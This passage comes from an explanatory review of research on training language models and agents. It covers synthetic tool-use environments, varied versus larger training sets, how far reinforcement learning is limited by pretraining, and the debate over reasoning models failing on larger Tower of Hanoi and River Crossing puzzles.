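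The tasks were hard enough to be useful for training. On a sample of 50, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the company's previous model, succeeded 12% of the time, and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time. Given four attempts at each task, the DeepSeek model solved 26% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 40%, so its successes were concentrated on the easier tasks.

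### Synthetic tasks against search and code

To test whether training on these tasks transfers to others, DeepSeek-AI started from the post-SFT version of DeepSeek-V3.2 and trained it by reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone, without long reasoning. It then tested the model on three benchmarks with tools and environments the model had not been trained on. In Tau2Bench, the agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The other two benchmarks use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. MCP-Mark sets tasks in services such as GitHub and Notion, and MCP-Universe includes tasks in financial analysis and navigation.

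Training on the synthetic tasks improved the model substantially on all three. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents covered only search and code, showed no such improvement. DeepSeek-AI plots these results as curves but doesn't list the scores. The finished DeepSeek-V3.2, which had all the training described above and more, scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | GPT-5 |
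|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2Bench | 77.2% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| MCP-Universe | 38.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| MCP-Mark | 26.5% | 38.0% | 50.9% |

The result suggests that a few thousand synthetic tasks of the right kind can produce transfer that a much larger amount of search and coding training does not. In the full training set, search and software tasks outnumber the synthetic ones by about seventeen to one. If the earlier model was trained on search and software sets of similar size, too little training is unlikely to explain its poor transfer.

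But the comparison uses two separate models, and DeepSeek-AI does not say that it matched their starting points or amounts of training. The synthetic tasks also resemble the tests more than search and coding do. Planning a trip and rebooking a flight both require an agent to satisfy a list of conditions by calling purpose-built functions on a database. The gain may therefore come from practising this kind of work rather than from practising it in 1,827 different environments. Training on 4,417 tasks from a single synthetic environment would help separate the two explanations.

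DeepSeek-AI was also testing its own model, and it ran the two MCP benchmarks in its own set-up because its search and browser tools might differ from the official ones.

### 12,000 varied examples against 48,000 similar ones

In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount of data more carefully, but used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They had Claude Sonnet 4 run real tools and then write questions that could be answered from the results, so every question had a checkable answer. Their 373 tools cover general uses, such as web search and running code, and the specialist subjects of finance, medicine, biology and academic research.

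One study compared two ways of enlarging a training set for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The first kept the total at 12,000 examples but used tools from four subjects instead of one. The second increased the number of examples from 12,000 to 48,000 but used only web research tasks, which an agent can solve with a search tool and a browsing tool. The model trained on 12,000 varied examples did better on unfamiliar benchmarks than the one trained on 48,000 similar examples. Adding web research examples mainly improved performance on web research, and on most of the unfamiliar benchmarks the model trained on the larger set fell further behind.

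With 48,000 examples in each set, the average score was 22.5 after training on web research and 32.2 after training on all 373 tools. The average may include a test built from *DIVE*'s own tools, since the scores on the nine unfamiliar benchmarks average only about 30. But one familiar test could explain only a small part of the gap of almost 10 points.

The web research set differed from the varied one in subject as well as in variety. Chen and colleagues also compared two more closely matched sets, which both started with finance and grew from 12,000 to 48,000 examples. Each example had its own selection of tools, so the number of different selections grew at a similar rate in both sets. The gains soon levelled off when all the tools still came from finance, but the model kept improving for longer when the new examples included tools from other subjects. Pang and Wang found a similar result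 with string equations, where new functions of a familiar kind added little.

The scores of the final model, which had 48,000 varied examples and then reinforcement learning on 3,200 problems, show where the gains were largest.

| Benchmark | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinSearchComp T2 (financial research) | 28.6% | 62.1% | 67.3% |
| GAIA (general research) | 22.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
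| Finance Agent Benchmark | 2.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 38.4% | 50.2% | 57.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 10.8% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Toolathlon (604 tools in 32 applications) | 0.9% | 4.7% | 8.3% |

The model gained over 30 points on the research and finance tests, whose subjects its training covered, but under 8 on fixing software, which was not a training subject. GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the worked answers for SFT, scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, so the trained model still had plenty of room to improve there. All these benchmarks are OOD in some respect, but the gains still depended on how well the training covered the subject.

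Narrow training could also make a model worse at other tasks. Several of *DIVE*'s authors had earlier helped build WebExplorer-8B, a model specialized for web research, from the same Qwen model. It scored 17.8% on MedAgentBench, less than half the original model's score.

Reinforcement learning added an average of 4.6 points after training on one subject and 5.6 points after training on four. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies the benefit of diversity. But the number of problems used for reinforcement learning also grew with the number of subjects, from 800 to 3,200, so the extra problems could explain the difference equally well.

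### Dividing a budget among apps, tasks and databases

Researchers at Apple measured how the best mixture changes with the size of the data set. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, had a language model write 64 apps, such as shops and music players, with a total of 10,472 functions for an agent to call. The number of training tasks is

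N = A × T × S,

where A is the number of apps, T the number of different instructions per app and S the number of starting databases per instruction. A budget of 4,096 tasks, for example, could pay for 4 apps with 1,024 instructions each, or 64 apps with 64 instructions each, or 64 apps with 16 instructions and 4 databases for each instruction.

Researchers trained 849 models of four sizes on different mixtures of training data and tested them on benchmarks with other tools. As the budget grew, adding apps became more useful than writing more instructions for the same apps. Reusing an instruction with a new database also became more useful than writing a new instruction.

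Szot and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts an agent's test score from the mixture, and checked it on the runs that used the most compute, which they had left out of the fit. Its average error was 0.029 on a normalized scale, against 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks. The number of tasks an agent had practised was therefore a poor guide to how well it would do elsewhere.

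The database result complicates the argument for new rules because a new database changes only the starting situation, which Zhang and colleagues would count as a new task in an old environment. A new database may help because the agent can't repeat a memorized sequence of calls. For example, an agent told to buy a red mug has to look up which mugs the shop sells.

This study and most of *DIVE*'s comparisons used SFT. Szot and colleagues say that running reinforcement learning on every mixture would have required too many resources.

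### One kind of programming problem or four

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a fixed-size comparison using reinforcement learning in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, but on single programming problems rather than tasks with tools. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated problems for four environments.

| Environment | What the model sees | What it must produce |
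|---|---|---|
| Induction | Example inputs and outputs | A program that produces them |
| Abduction | A program and its output | An input that gives this output |
| Deduction | A program and its input | The output |
| Fuzzing | A program and a test of it | A valid input that makes the test fail |

One copy of Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 20,000 induction problems and another on 5,000 problems from each environment. The second did significantly better on two mathematics benchmarks, which neither had trained for. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, the second scored slightly lower than the first with one attempt per problem but higher with ten. Induction is the environment most like ordinary contest problems, so training only on induction seems to have made the first model more reliable on a familiar kind of problem but left it with fewer ways to solve one.

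Sancaktar and colleagues also compared the 20,000 problems from four environments with 25,000 real contest problems. For both Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the smaller but more varied set led to better results in mathematics and a higher pass@10 on LiveCodeBench. Adding real problems did little for the Qwen model, whose progress levelled off early with either 25,000 or 81,000 of them. They show all these results as curves, without listing the scores.

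The comparison with real problems changes several things at once, including who wrote the problems and probably how hard they are. The comparison between one and four environments changes fewer things, but the number of environments may not have caused the gain in mathematics. Deduction and abduction require the model to work through a program's calculations itself, which is closer to mathematics than writing a program is. If 20,000 deduction problems alone produced the same gain, the content of the new problems would explain it better than their variety.

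### More problems or more solutions

Developers can make training data more varied by adding new problems or by collecting several different solutions to each one. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes both approaches. New problems improve coverage and generalization, especially at difficulty levels underrepresented in the existing data. Adding correct solutions to each problem steadily improves performance outside the training domains, where MiniMax says most of the benefit appears.

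The claim makes sense if the extra solutions use different methods. If a model already has one reliable method, learning another helps little on familiar problems, but the second method may work on an unfamiliar problem where the first fails. The claim is also consistent with the results of Hou and colleagues, who improved transfer from SFT by collecting more solutions to the same mathematics problems.

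However, MiniMax gives no scores for this comparison and doesn't say how many solutions per problem it tried or which tests it used. MiniMax also says that the best balance between new problems and new solutions under a fixed computing budget changes between stages of training. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding, which is a large developer's account of its own practice.

At every stage of reinforcement learning, MiniMax mixes reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general questions, because training on agent tasks alone risks damaging other abilities and training on one domain after another erodes earlier gains. DeepSeek-AI also combines its domains in one stage, for a similar reason. Neither developer's paper reports a controlled comparison of mixed and separate training.

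### When the tests resemble the training

Developers often model synthetic workplaces on the benchmarks they use to test their models. MiniMax built its training data for office work around GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, and included some of the benchmark's own tasks. It reports a score of 50.0 on GDPval-AA, a version of the same benchmark, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar office work.

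Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-World*, report one of the largest gains from adding environments. They trained models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and the average score on four groups of test tasks rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Most of the improvement came from the first 500 environments.

The starting figure is the score of Qwen3-8B without any of this training, so the rise includes the effect of learning to use tools at all. Half of the rise comes from web search, one of the four task groups, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. The score on database tasks from MCP-Mark, another group, rose from 4.8% to 19.9%, but the trained model still scored under 5% on the GitHub, Notion and browser tasks in the same benchmark. Many of the training environments also started from descriptions of real MCP services, the type of service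 that MCP-Mark tests. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they held the amount of training fixed as they added environments.

Agents run inside a harness, a program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Changing the harness can lower an agent's score even when the tasks are similar. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, compares two models, one trained on 8,000 trajectories from Claude Code and the other on 8,000 from OpenClaw. The model trained with Claude Code scored 24.2 to the other's 16.1 in a test that used Claude Code, while the model trained with OpenClaw led by 6.2 points in a test that used OpenClaw. The models had apparently learned the conventions of their harness as well as the work itself. To reduce this dependence, MiniMax varies the harness while collecting its training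 data.

The Tencent and Fudan team also fine-tuned two models on trajectories from its 16,700 simulated workplaces. A model that had only been pretrained improved from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, while one that its developer had already trained further improved from 79.4 to 82.4. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 91.0 on the same test without this data. More workplaces of this kind would probably help the strongest models of late 2026 less, at least on professional tasks that their training already covers.

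## How much depends on what the model learned before

The Tencent and Fudan team's simulated workplaces helped a model with only pretraining far more than one its developer had already trained further. This suggests that what a model has already learned affects how much new data can add. Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, so earlier training limits what it can achieve. If they are right, using more varied problems in reinforcement learning will not fix a model's failures on unfamiliar ones, and developers would have to broaden the data used for pretraining or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) instead.

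### Base models catch up with enough attempts

The best-known evidence for a limit comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models trained with RLVR to their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

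Lucky guesses seem to explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school-level problems that the models rarely got right. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. Programming problems showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

In one training run, pass@1 on the 2,000 training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Sampling the trained model with more randomness helped only slightly, so a loss of randomness can't fully explain the fall.

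Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what the version trained by reinforcement learning can do. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. They also found that the base model gave the trained model's answers a high probability, but they checked this on only two problems. But a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers beat its base model however many attempts they were given, which fits the idea that new abilities have to come from outside the model.

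### Narrow training sets and longer training

Nathan Lambert objected that the training sets were too narrow. According to the news site The Decoder, he considered MATH and GSM8K useful for controlled experiments but poorly suited to revealing the "fundamental limits" of reinforcement learning. His objection applies to most of the mathematics models, which had trained only on those two sets, but not to the programming models, which produced the same results. One of them had trained on 12,000 contest-style problems. However, each model had trained on a single subject, so Yue and colleagues did not test whether more varied problems would have changed the outcome.

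NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL, is the main reply to Yue and colleagues. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that training for more steps expanded the range of problems a model could solve, although progress stalled after thousands of steps. The improvement included generated puzzles that base models do poorly on. ProRL-1.5B-v2, the later model that stopped improving, was trained on problems from five areas, so its training was both longer and more varied than that of the models Yue and colleagues tested. NVIDIA's result therefore doesn't show whether the length or the variety of the training matters.

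*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shares four authors with ProRL, but still found that more questions went from solved to unsolved after RLVR than the other way round, across the models and benchmarks tested. Training can therefore add some solutions while removing others, and a single pass@k score shows only the net change.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for where in an answer the gain from reinforcement learning arises. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write answers with occasional help from the trained model. At each step, both models ranked the possible next tokens. If they agreed on the most likely one, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model chose it.

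The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. This seems to strongly support the view that the base model already had the necessary skills, since it wrote the rest.

Two further tests complicate the view that training only amplified what the base model already preferred. If it did, a sampling method that favours the base model's likelier answers should produce a similar gain, but this method added only 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 and nothing consistent on AIME. The second test kept the same opening word and replaced the trained model's choice with the base model's first choice wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy was only 14.7%. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% of them is about 250 choices per answer. The base model could carry out most of the steps, but training had taught the other model what to choose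 at the points that mattered.

The mixed method also kept more of the base model's variety. Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The mixed method runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts.

### Controlling what a model saw in pretraining

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data Qwen and Llama were pretrained on, so experiments on those models can't establish whether a skill was new. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic word problems. This Yue is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.

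A program creates a network of quantities, each calculated from others by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. It then turns the network into a story about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same network can appear in any of these settings. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate quantity is also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

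This allows two separate tests of generalization. The first uses problems that combine more operations than the model has practised. The second puts familiar arithmetic in an unfamiliar kind of story.

### The edge of competence

For the depth test, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Within 128 attempts, the pretrained model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Zhang, Neubig and Yue then trained copies of this model with GRPO on about 200,000 problems each, drawn from different ranges of difficulty.

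On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the copy had trained on. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on standard benchmarks. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both sets of harder problems, by up to 42%. The model had learned to solve problems it previously could not solve in 128 attempts, including some longer than any it had trained on.

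Training on problems with 7 to 10 operations or with 17 to 20 soon stopped raising the reward. Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the practice problems lie at the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

The second condition follows largely from how GRPO works, because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. Learning can start with a very low success rate. If a model solves a problem within 128 attempts half the time, its chance on a single attempt is only about 0.5%. A group of six answers, the size used here, would contain a correct one about 3% of the time. Over 200,000 such problems, the model would still have more than 6,000 groups to learn from.

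The edge of what the model can solve also moves as the model improves, so Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest retesting the problems periodically and choosing new ones. Zeng and colleagues' environments adjust their difficulty on a similar principle. On this account, pretraining determines which problems reinforcement learning can start with, but the model can later progress beyond them.

Pretraining also affected how much reinforcement learning helped. In another set of runs, Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of the hardest problems in pretraining and kept the reinforcement learning the same. Reinforcement learning helped most when these problems made up 20% of pretraining, adding over 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the pretrained model was already better and reinforcement learning added less.

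### How much exposure a new context needs

In the other test, almost all the pretraining stories were of one kind, such as zoo stories. A second kind, such as school stories, was rare or absent. The table shows how the result varied with the amount of the second kind in pretraining and in reinforcement learning.

| Second story's share of pretraining | Operations in those problems | Share of reinforcement learning | Result on the second story |
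|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.1% | 2 | 50% | Failed to transfer |
| 1% | 2 | 50% | Succeeded, even with 20 operations |
| 1% | 2 | 0% or 1% | Little transfer |
| 1% | 2 | 10% | Pass@128 rose by over 76 points |
| 0.1% | 2 to 20 | 0% | Substantial transfer |

The first row matters most to anyone hoping to fix a weakness by adding new kinds of problem. Half of the reinforcement learning problems were about the second story, but the model still failed because it had learned too little about that story beforehand. In the second row, a small amount of the simplest material in pretraining was enough for the model to apply the long chains of arithmetic it had learned from the first story to the second.

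In the last row, 0.1% exposure was enough when it included problems of every length, so the 1% threshold is not a general law. Even 1% is about 100 million tokens, which is a lot of text. These models had also read only word problems, so one with no exposure to the second story did not know the words in it. A model pretrained on much of the web would rarely have that problem. For a large model, the equivalent of an unseen story is more likely to be a private company's software or a newly invented notation than a story about schools.

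### What mid-training adds

Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which a model continues to predict text, but on material closer to its later tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue asked how a fixed amount of computing should be divided between the two later stages. By their formula, reinforcement learning on one problem costs as much as

(5/3) × 6 answers × 2,048 tokens = 20,480 tokens

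of mid-training, or ten worked solutions of the maximum length.

Splitting the training budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The model was most accurate on a single attempt at problems with 11 to 14 operations when 80% of the budget went to mid-training. Problems with 15 to 20 operations needed more reinforcement learning. With the larger budgets, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on these problems, so mid-training seems to have helped the model get started with less compute but not to have been essential.

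### When the starting success rate is zero

Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give the idea of a limit a mathematical form. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability Q. They show that the best possible model under this objective solves it with probability

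aQ / (1 − Q + aQ), where a = e^(1/β).

Training multiplies the odds of success by a. If a is 100, a success rate of 1% rises to about 50%, a rate of 0.001% rises to only 0.1%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

The formula is correct, but it restricts real training less than it seems to. Zhang, Neubig and Yue set β to 0.001, which makes a equal to e^1000, a number with 435 digits. Multiplying the odds by that much could raise almost any success rate above zero to nearly 100%. Some developers omit the penalty. The practical obstacle is that training has to sample a correct answer before it can reinforce one. The formula also treats each problem separately, but training a neural network on one problem changes its answers to others.

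Ni and colleagues tested how pretraining affects what reinforcement learning can add, using transformers with 45 million parameters trained from scratch. The problems involved two operations on strings. One replaces every character according to a fixed table, so that TSKE3 becomes 4EUOT. The other moves the first character to the end, which turns TSKE3 into SKE3T. Models pretrained on one and two replacements in a row never solved problems with three, even after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Models pretrained on each operation separately never solved problems that combined them, before or after GRPO. When combined problems made up just 2.5% of pretraining, the models solved 75% of them before GRPO, and GRPO then raised that score by as much as 10 percentage points.

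The one exception was models pretrained on problems with two and three replacements. Their pretraining included no problems with one replacement, and they initially solved none, but GRPO on such problems raised their accuracy by 6 points. Ni and colleagues point out that the longer problems include single replacements as steps, so pretraining had already covered the skill in another form.

Differences in pretraining probably explain why these models failed on longer chains, while those in the word-problem experiment solved problems well beyond their pretraining lengths. After pretraining on nine lengths, the word-problem model could already solve some problems at the next few lengths, whereas these models, pretrained on only two, could solve none. Practice on several lengths may teach a model to continue for as many steps as a problem requires. The string-function experiment of Yuan and colleagues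 also used a much larger model, whose pretraining text almost certainly included nested functions.

Ni and colleagues found signs of the same dependence in ordinary models. After training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B gained 31.2 points on MATH-500 but 5.2 on PharmDB, a clinical test. With the same method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 1.4 points on MATH-500 and 16.7 on PharmDB. Ni and colleagues did not measure how much mathematics or medicine either model had already been trained on.

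### One training example

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out skills that a model already has, it should not need many problems to do so. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, which raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The model's average over six mathematics benchmarks was 35.7% with the single problem and 35.9% with the larger set.

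One problem that worked well concerns the wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The only hard part is the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, and the base model usually reached that step without any training. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the cube root is about 12.7. The base model gave 12.8 in 6.3% of its attempts, so about 41% of its groups of eight answers contained at least one to reinforce.

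A problem like this can't teach a model geometry, probability or number theory, yet training on it improved the model's results in all seven areas of MATH-500. The knowledge must have come from earlier training, and reinforcement learning made the model use it.

Some of what the model learned was even simpler. Before training, it responded to one test problem by repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues tried different stored answers to the sail problem. They also tried training with no reward, using only a term that encourages more varied output.

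| Training | Best score on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Sail problem, answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Sail problem, answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Sail problem, answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Sail problem, answer 929725 | 64.4% |
| Variety term only, no reward | 63.4% |

About 70% of the improvement appeared without any information about which answers were right. More varied output probably helped the model stop repeating itself and finish its answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short reinforcement learning on small models mostly changes formatting, and that longer training adds a modest gain in reasoning. The paper examined 29 school-level problems that the same Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

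"One example" also understates how much practice the model had. Each training step used 1,024 answers to the sail problem, so 1,860 steps used about 1.9 million. By then, its answers to that problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems were still clear and accurate. Wang and colleagues had also used a preliminary run on all 1,209 candidate problems to rank them, although many other problems, including some ranked low, produced gains of about 30 points.

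The effect was much smaller in a model with less mathematical pretraining. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem, but only to 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already reasoned at length and finished its answers, gained an average of 6.9 points from one problem and 10.5 from sixteen. Adding problems helped most when the model had less to gain from just learning to answer properly.

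*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the result beyond mathematics. Training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An invented problem that combined several subjects worked better than any single existing one. Even with this little data, the range of skills the training problems require seems to matter more than the number of problems.

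### Eight problems or 2,048

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked when such small training sets are enough. They removed problems that a model always or never solved in 16 attempts, then randomly selected 8 to 2,048 of the rest. They recorded the step at which the training reward first reached 99% of its maximum, which they call saturation.

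The table covers training on eight problems. The last column compares it with training on 2,048 problems for the same number of steps, averaged over tests from the same subject.

| Model and subject | Steps to saturation | Gain by then | Advantage of 2,048 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | 302 | 29.7 (MATH-500) | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 170 | 32.1 (MATH-500) | −0.5 |
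| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 55 | 10.8 (MATH-500) | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, science | 61 | 1.8 (SCP-Hard) | 5.1 |

Training the Qwen models on 256 times as many problems made almost no difference. The Llama model learned to solve its eight training problems much sooner and improved less on other problems. The last column understates how much extra data helps Llama, because it compares results at step 55, before a larger set can have had much effect. Over full training runs, Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalize well.

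The Llama models gave more varied answers than the Qwen models throughout, although Rahman and colleagues had expected that Llama's answers might lack variety. The Llama models' reasoning more often failed to support the final answer, which suggests that they were memorizing answers to the practice problems.

Some of the Qwen models' gains had little to do with the subject they practised. Training on eight problems about graphs (networks and grids) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points. Those problems can't have taught it that much mathematics, so the gain again seems to come from a skill it already had.

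The best evidence that earlier training is responsible comes from an experiment that changed it. Rahman and colleagues took Llama-3.2-3B before any instruction training, continued pretraining it on mathematics, and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model could then generalize from scarce data, which it had previously failed to do. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not work. Continued pretraining strengthened the effect of the reasoning but could not replace it. So a small training set is enough only if the model has already learned a usable way to reason about the subject.

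### How training loses solutions

To explain the falling pass@k that Yue and colleagues reported, Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model loses solutions when its training data show which path to take but not why. In their word-problem experiment, pass@k held up only when each problem came with both a written and a Python solution.

One experiment isolated this in a task where a model must find the value of a variable through a chain of sums, such as m = n + 12 and k = m + 3. Several chains start from the same variable, but only one leads to the target. Working forward requires picking a chain at the start without any stated reason, while working backward from the target requires no choice. With forward solutions, pass@k at large k rose and then fell as training continued, and the model became equally confident in right and wrong choices. With backward solutions, pass@k stayed nearly perfect.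 Adding a short reason for each choice to the forward solutions also prevented the fall.

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but the contrast between forward and backward solutions also appeared with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the algorithm alone is not to blame, though Nguyen and colleagues checked it only on this artificial task.

A lower pass@k after training doesn't always mean that a model has lost the ability to solve a problem. When Nguyen and colleagues made fine-tuned models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters start their answers with one of eight likely first tokens, chosen at random, pass@k at large k recovered much of what it had lost. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* found that the first word also affects a base model, which achieved 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning when made to begin with "Alright".

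None of these studies tests a model close to the best of late 2026. The largest model Yue and colleagues used has 32 billion parameters, and the experiments that fully control pretraining use models with at most 500 million. The strongest models were trained on far more data in pretraining and mid-training, so many more problems should be within their competence or at its edge, and reinforcement learning has more to build on. Training on a handful of examples should also help them less than it helps Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, because they already finish their answers and reason at length.

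## What the strongest models of 2026 still get wrong

The companies behind the strongest models keep their training data secret, so outsiders can only guess which test problems are out-of-distribution for them. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *The Illusion of Thinking* when they compared scores on two years of the AIME mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but the models scored lower. The older problems may have leaked into the training data, though the comparison can't prove it. The researchers turned to puzzles whose size they could control, and their results started a long argument about whether reasoning models can handle anything unfamiliar.

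### Four puzzles and a collapse

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

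Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave these puzzles to models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each size. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also began using fewer tokens to reason, although they had plenty left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

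A puzzle that takes fewer moves can still be harder for a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models rarely encountered them in training. If so, the failure came from a gap in the training data, but the researchers had no way to check.

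### Output limits, impossible crossings and small errors

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment by Lawsen (2025), who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Its most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and scored the models as failing them. They have since removed the unsolvable puzzles, but point out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

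Lawsen also argues that long answers ran into output limits. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. Lawsen acknowledges that this limit can't explain a collapse that starts at seven or eight disks. He suggests that the models stop early because they predict that the full answer would be too long. But stopping early would not by itself produce wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

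When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they produced one with very high accuracy, though he ran only a few trials. The models had therefore learned the method. But this is poor evidence of transfer, because the program is a textbook exercise that Shojaee and colleagues think was probably in the training data.

A third explanation, which could also apply to OMEGA's long divisions, is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.73% of the time would solve the puzzle 84% of the time with six disks, 50% with eight and 6% with ten.

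*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation. The researchers asked models for only the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, and they numbered the disks in random order so that the models could not recite a memorized solution. Accuracy fell as c grew, in the pattern that accumulating small random errors would produce. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' reasoning had not failed.

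Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out a related explanation, that random sampling caused the failures, by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. It still failed at eight disks. This shows only that random sampling was not the main cause, since a model's most likely next move can also be wrong.

Even so, a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. A model that completes the 31 moves for five disks 95% of the time should, at the same error rate per move, complete the 255 moves for eight disks 66% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks but got almost none of its attempted solutions right at eight. Each move apparently became harder as the stack grew, perhaps because the model had more disks to keep track of.

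### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers asked for a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks, which is further evidence that output limits don't fully explain the failures.

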